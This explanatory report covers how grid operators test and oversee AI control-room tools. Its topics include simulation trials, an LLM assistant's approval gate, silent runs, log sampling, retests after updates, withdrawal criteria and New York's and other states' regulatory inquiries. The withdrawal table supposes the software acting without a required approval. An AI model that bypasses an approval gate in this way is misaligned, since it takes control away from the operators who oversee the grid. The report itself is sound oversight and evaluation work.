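The AI4REALNET project has the most detailed published evaluation plan for this kind of tool. Its *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two validation campaigns that are to produce all of the project's results. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a summary of the year to September 2025, lists 62 indicators and 12 scenarios covering the power grid, railways and air traffic. Software called perturbation agents simulates cyberattacks and failures, and recovery metrics describe how well the system copes afterwards. The tests with people use a shared interface, InteractiveAI. The plan also includes measures of long-term effects and of how people and AI learn together.

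The perturbation agents mainly test whether the AI withstands a disturbance. An assessor could run the same disturbances with an operator at the console and record whether the operator or the AI detects each one first. If the assessor tested 62 independent indicators at the usual 5% level, about three would show a significant difference by chance even if the tool made no difference. A TSO that borrows the list of indicators should therefore choose, before the trial begins, the two or three that will decide the outcome.

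CORDIS includes results for algorithms but none from operators. For example, one agent that learned by imitation did better than agents trained with deep reinforcement learning. *AINETUS*, a presentation by Bessa, the project's coordinator, sets out plans to bring the software components together on a computer at RTE in April 2026 and publish the last release in March 2027, when the project ends, so results from operators may still come.

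PNNL has the facilities for a proper trial at its Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center, which contains two working control rooms. A training company has taught power system operators and support staff there for ten years. According to PNNL's *The Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center Marks 20 Years of Advancing Grid Innovation* (2026), these courses also let researchers study how real operators think. The courses could solve the recruitment problem that left the 2022 experiments with one participant each. PNNL and other national laboratories are assessing whether the industry needs a shared test bed for future control rooms.

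In May, PNNL (2026) launched a programme called EVE@PNNL (Enhanced Visibility and Event Response), which starts in this simulator. Its staff want grid operators to try AI tools there, where mistakes have no real consequences, and hope this will make utilities more confident about using AI. In July, PNNL (2026) announced that it would work with Amazon Web Services to develop and evaluate tools that combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of physics. These might help operators decide, for instance, which lines to switch off during a wildfire.

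None of these announcements includes a trial design, a number of operators or a result. If the team that develops a tool also evaluates it and hopes to raise confidence in it, another team should choose the seeded faults and the pass marks. The aims on PNNL's project page go beyond advice to autonomous reconfiguration and controlled islanding, in which part of the grid separates and runs on its own. Operators would not approve these actions beforehand, so the trial would have to show whether they understand what the software has done and can reverse it.

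Having tested the approval gate, Mylonas and colleagues next plan a study with operators. Each operator would work in a simulated control room both with the ordinary dashboard alone and with the assistant. The researchers would compare how long operators take to reach an insight, how many errors they make and how well their trust matches the assistant's accuracy. They would also check whether operators notice when the assistant has used the wrong source. The paper came out in September 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by October.

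This design would fill the most obvious gap in their evidence, but the assistant will make few errors on its own. The model chose the wrong source or argument in about 3.5% of ordinary questions, so 12 operators with 40 questions each would see roughly 17 errors in total, and some operators might see none. The researchers will probably have to plant wrong answers, such as solar figures in reply to a question about wind. Their list of measures also omits whether operators refuse a wrong action, so a study that follows it will show how well operators read the assistant's answers but not how well they use the approval gate.

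### Running the tool silently

After a successful trial, the TSO can connect the tool to live data without showing its recommendations to operators. The tool records what it would have recommended, and engineers later compare this with what the operators did.

Suppose the tool makes 12 proposals a day for 90 days, or 1,080 proposals, and engineers judge 11 of them wrong. The error rate is about 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. The TSO needs this estimate from its own grid to set a realistic error rate for later trials. The 11 wrong proposals are also better test material than invented ones, because the tool made these errors itself.

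The comparison is limited because an operator who opens a breaker changes how the grid develops, so nobody can observe the outcome of the tool's plan. Engineers can replay the moment on the digital twin, but an error in the twin would affect both the proposal and the replay. A difference between the operator's action and the tool's plan doesn't necessarily mean that either was wrong. The engineers who judge the plans should not know which came from the software.

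A silent run also can't measure how much operators rely on the advice, since they don't see it. The run's length matters more than the number of proposals, because 90 days in spring include no winter peak and perhaps no major storm.

### Reviewing logs and practising without the tool

Once operators use the tool, the TSO has to sample the approvals in the log as well as the refusals, because operators who rely too much on the tool will approve decisions they should have questioned. Most organisations would naturally review the refusals, since in those cases somebody disagreed and wrote down why.

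Suppose operators approve 570 of 600 proposals in a month. Two experienced colleagues re-examine a random sample of 60 approvals and find three that the operator should have refused. That suggests nearly 30 wrong approvals in the month, though the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 79. If none of them did any harm, the control room would probably not have noticed them. Reviewers should see only what was on the screen at the time, because hindsight makes mistakes look obvious. A wind forecast that turned out wrong at noon may have been the best one available at nine.

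The TSO should also run two or three simulator sessions a year without the tool, to compare each operator's results with their own from before deployment. One slow session may just reflect a bad day, but if most operators take longer to find a workable plan than they did two years earlier, the TSO should add practice before they become too slow to meet the deadlines in its manual. It could also switch off the recommender in the real control room for an hour when the grid is quiet, with advance notice and a second operator present. Unlike planting a fault, this puts nothing false on the screens, and everyone knows that the tool is off.

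### Retesting after an update

Even an update that looks minor can invalidate earlier results. The EEPower trade press article *Arizona's AI docket previews what utilities will need to prove* recommends that utilities log every retraining and update as they would a change to a protection relay's settings. Each log entry should trigger a test suited to the change.

| What changes | What to retest | With operators? |
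|---|---|---|
| The language model or its instructions | Accuracy on a fixed set of questions, then a few planted wrong answers | Yes |
| The list of tools, or what a tool can alter | The approval gate, with missing, expired and mismatched approvals | No |
| The network model or a data source | The twin's flows against live measurements | No |
| The layout of the screen or the order of options | Faults whose visible cue has moved | Yes |
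| The objective or its limits | Plans that break a promise or endanger a crew | Yes |

Mylonas and colleagues' comparison of four language models shows why the first row matters. Their approval gate worked with all four, but Mistral-Nemo chose the wrong tool or argument in 3.2% of ordinary questions and the larger gpt-oss 20B in 6.5%. An operator who asked 40 questions a shift would get about one wrong answer with Mistral-Nemo and two or three with gpt-oss 20B. The researchers had developed the instructions with Mistral-Nemo, so gpt-oss 20B might do better with instructions of its own. A TSO that changes only the model could still double the number of errors its operators have to catch.

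Software that becomes more accurate also needs a retest. If errors fall from one in 50 proposals to one in 500, operators may stop looking for them, and the few that remain could more easily go unnoticed. The retest can be small, perhaps ten exposures with different operators each time, as long as the TSO uses new faults. The TSO also has to know when the software is updated, so its contract should forbid the supplier from changing a model without notice.

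### When to withdraw the tool

The TSO should decide in advance what would make it restrict or remove the tool, because after two years of use there will always be a reason to wait. Withdrawal need not be total. Often it is enough to lower the software's right for one class of action, from acting after approval to recommending. The conditions might look like this:

| Event | Immediate response | Condition for return |
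|---|---|---|
| The software acts without a required approval | Disconnect it from everything it can change | Engineers find the cause and repeat the gate tests |
| An operator approves a harmful action on the live grid | The software may only recommend that class of action | Operators pass a trial that includes the same fault |
| Operators accept two or more of ten seeded faults in a retest | The same, for the classes concerned | A larger trial meets the original pass mark |
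| The supplier changes the model without notice | Go back to the tested version | The tests for that change are complete |

The threshold of two in ten is a compromise between missing problems and restricting well-supervised tools. Operators who accept 5% of wrong proposals in the long run would reach it by chance in about 9% of retests, and those who accept 30% would reach it in about 85%. A threshold of one would catch more problems but would restrict a well-supervised tool in 40% of retests.

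If, however, the sessions without the tool show that operators can no longer clear an ordinary overload by hand in time, taking the tool away at once would make the grid less safe. The TSO would first have to rebuild their skills with the tool still available, and only then decide whether to withdraw it. The longer it waits, the riskier it becomes to switch the software off, which gives the supplier more bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal.

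### What regulators are asking for

State regulators in the United States have begun to ask utilities which AI systems they use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The utilities must also disclose their AI policies, procedures and protocols, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The order defines AI to include systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the inventory would cover both load forecasting and switching recommenders. The regulators name risks including invented information, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness".

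WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) adds that the utilities will have to report twice a year, and that the commission will use the information to decide what regulation is needed. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls the inquiry an audit, but it starts with the utilities' reports on themselves. The first reports are due in mid-November, so there are no findings yet. The uses mentioned so far include customer service, inspections, outage prediction and the analysis of drone images of vegetation. None is a control room tool that proposes remedial actions. The order is addressed to utilities, so it appears not to cover the separate organisation that runs New York's high-voltage grid.

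Other states are at an earlier stage. In March, a commissioner in Arizona opened a docket on the use of AI in utilities' daily operations, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026). Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have asked the state's regulator for a review that would cover how much human oversight each AI system has, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

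Regulators assessing human oversight could ask a utility how many wrong proposals operators faced in the last test, how many they accepted, and which software version they were using. They would learn more from these answers than from the statement that "an operator approves every action", which describes only formal authority.
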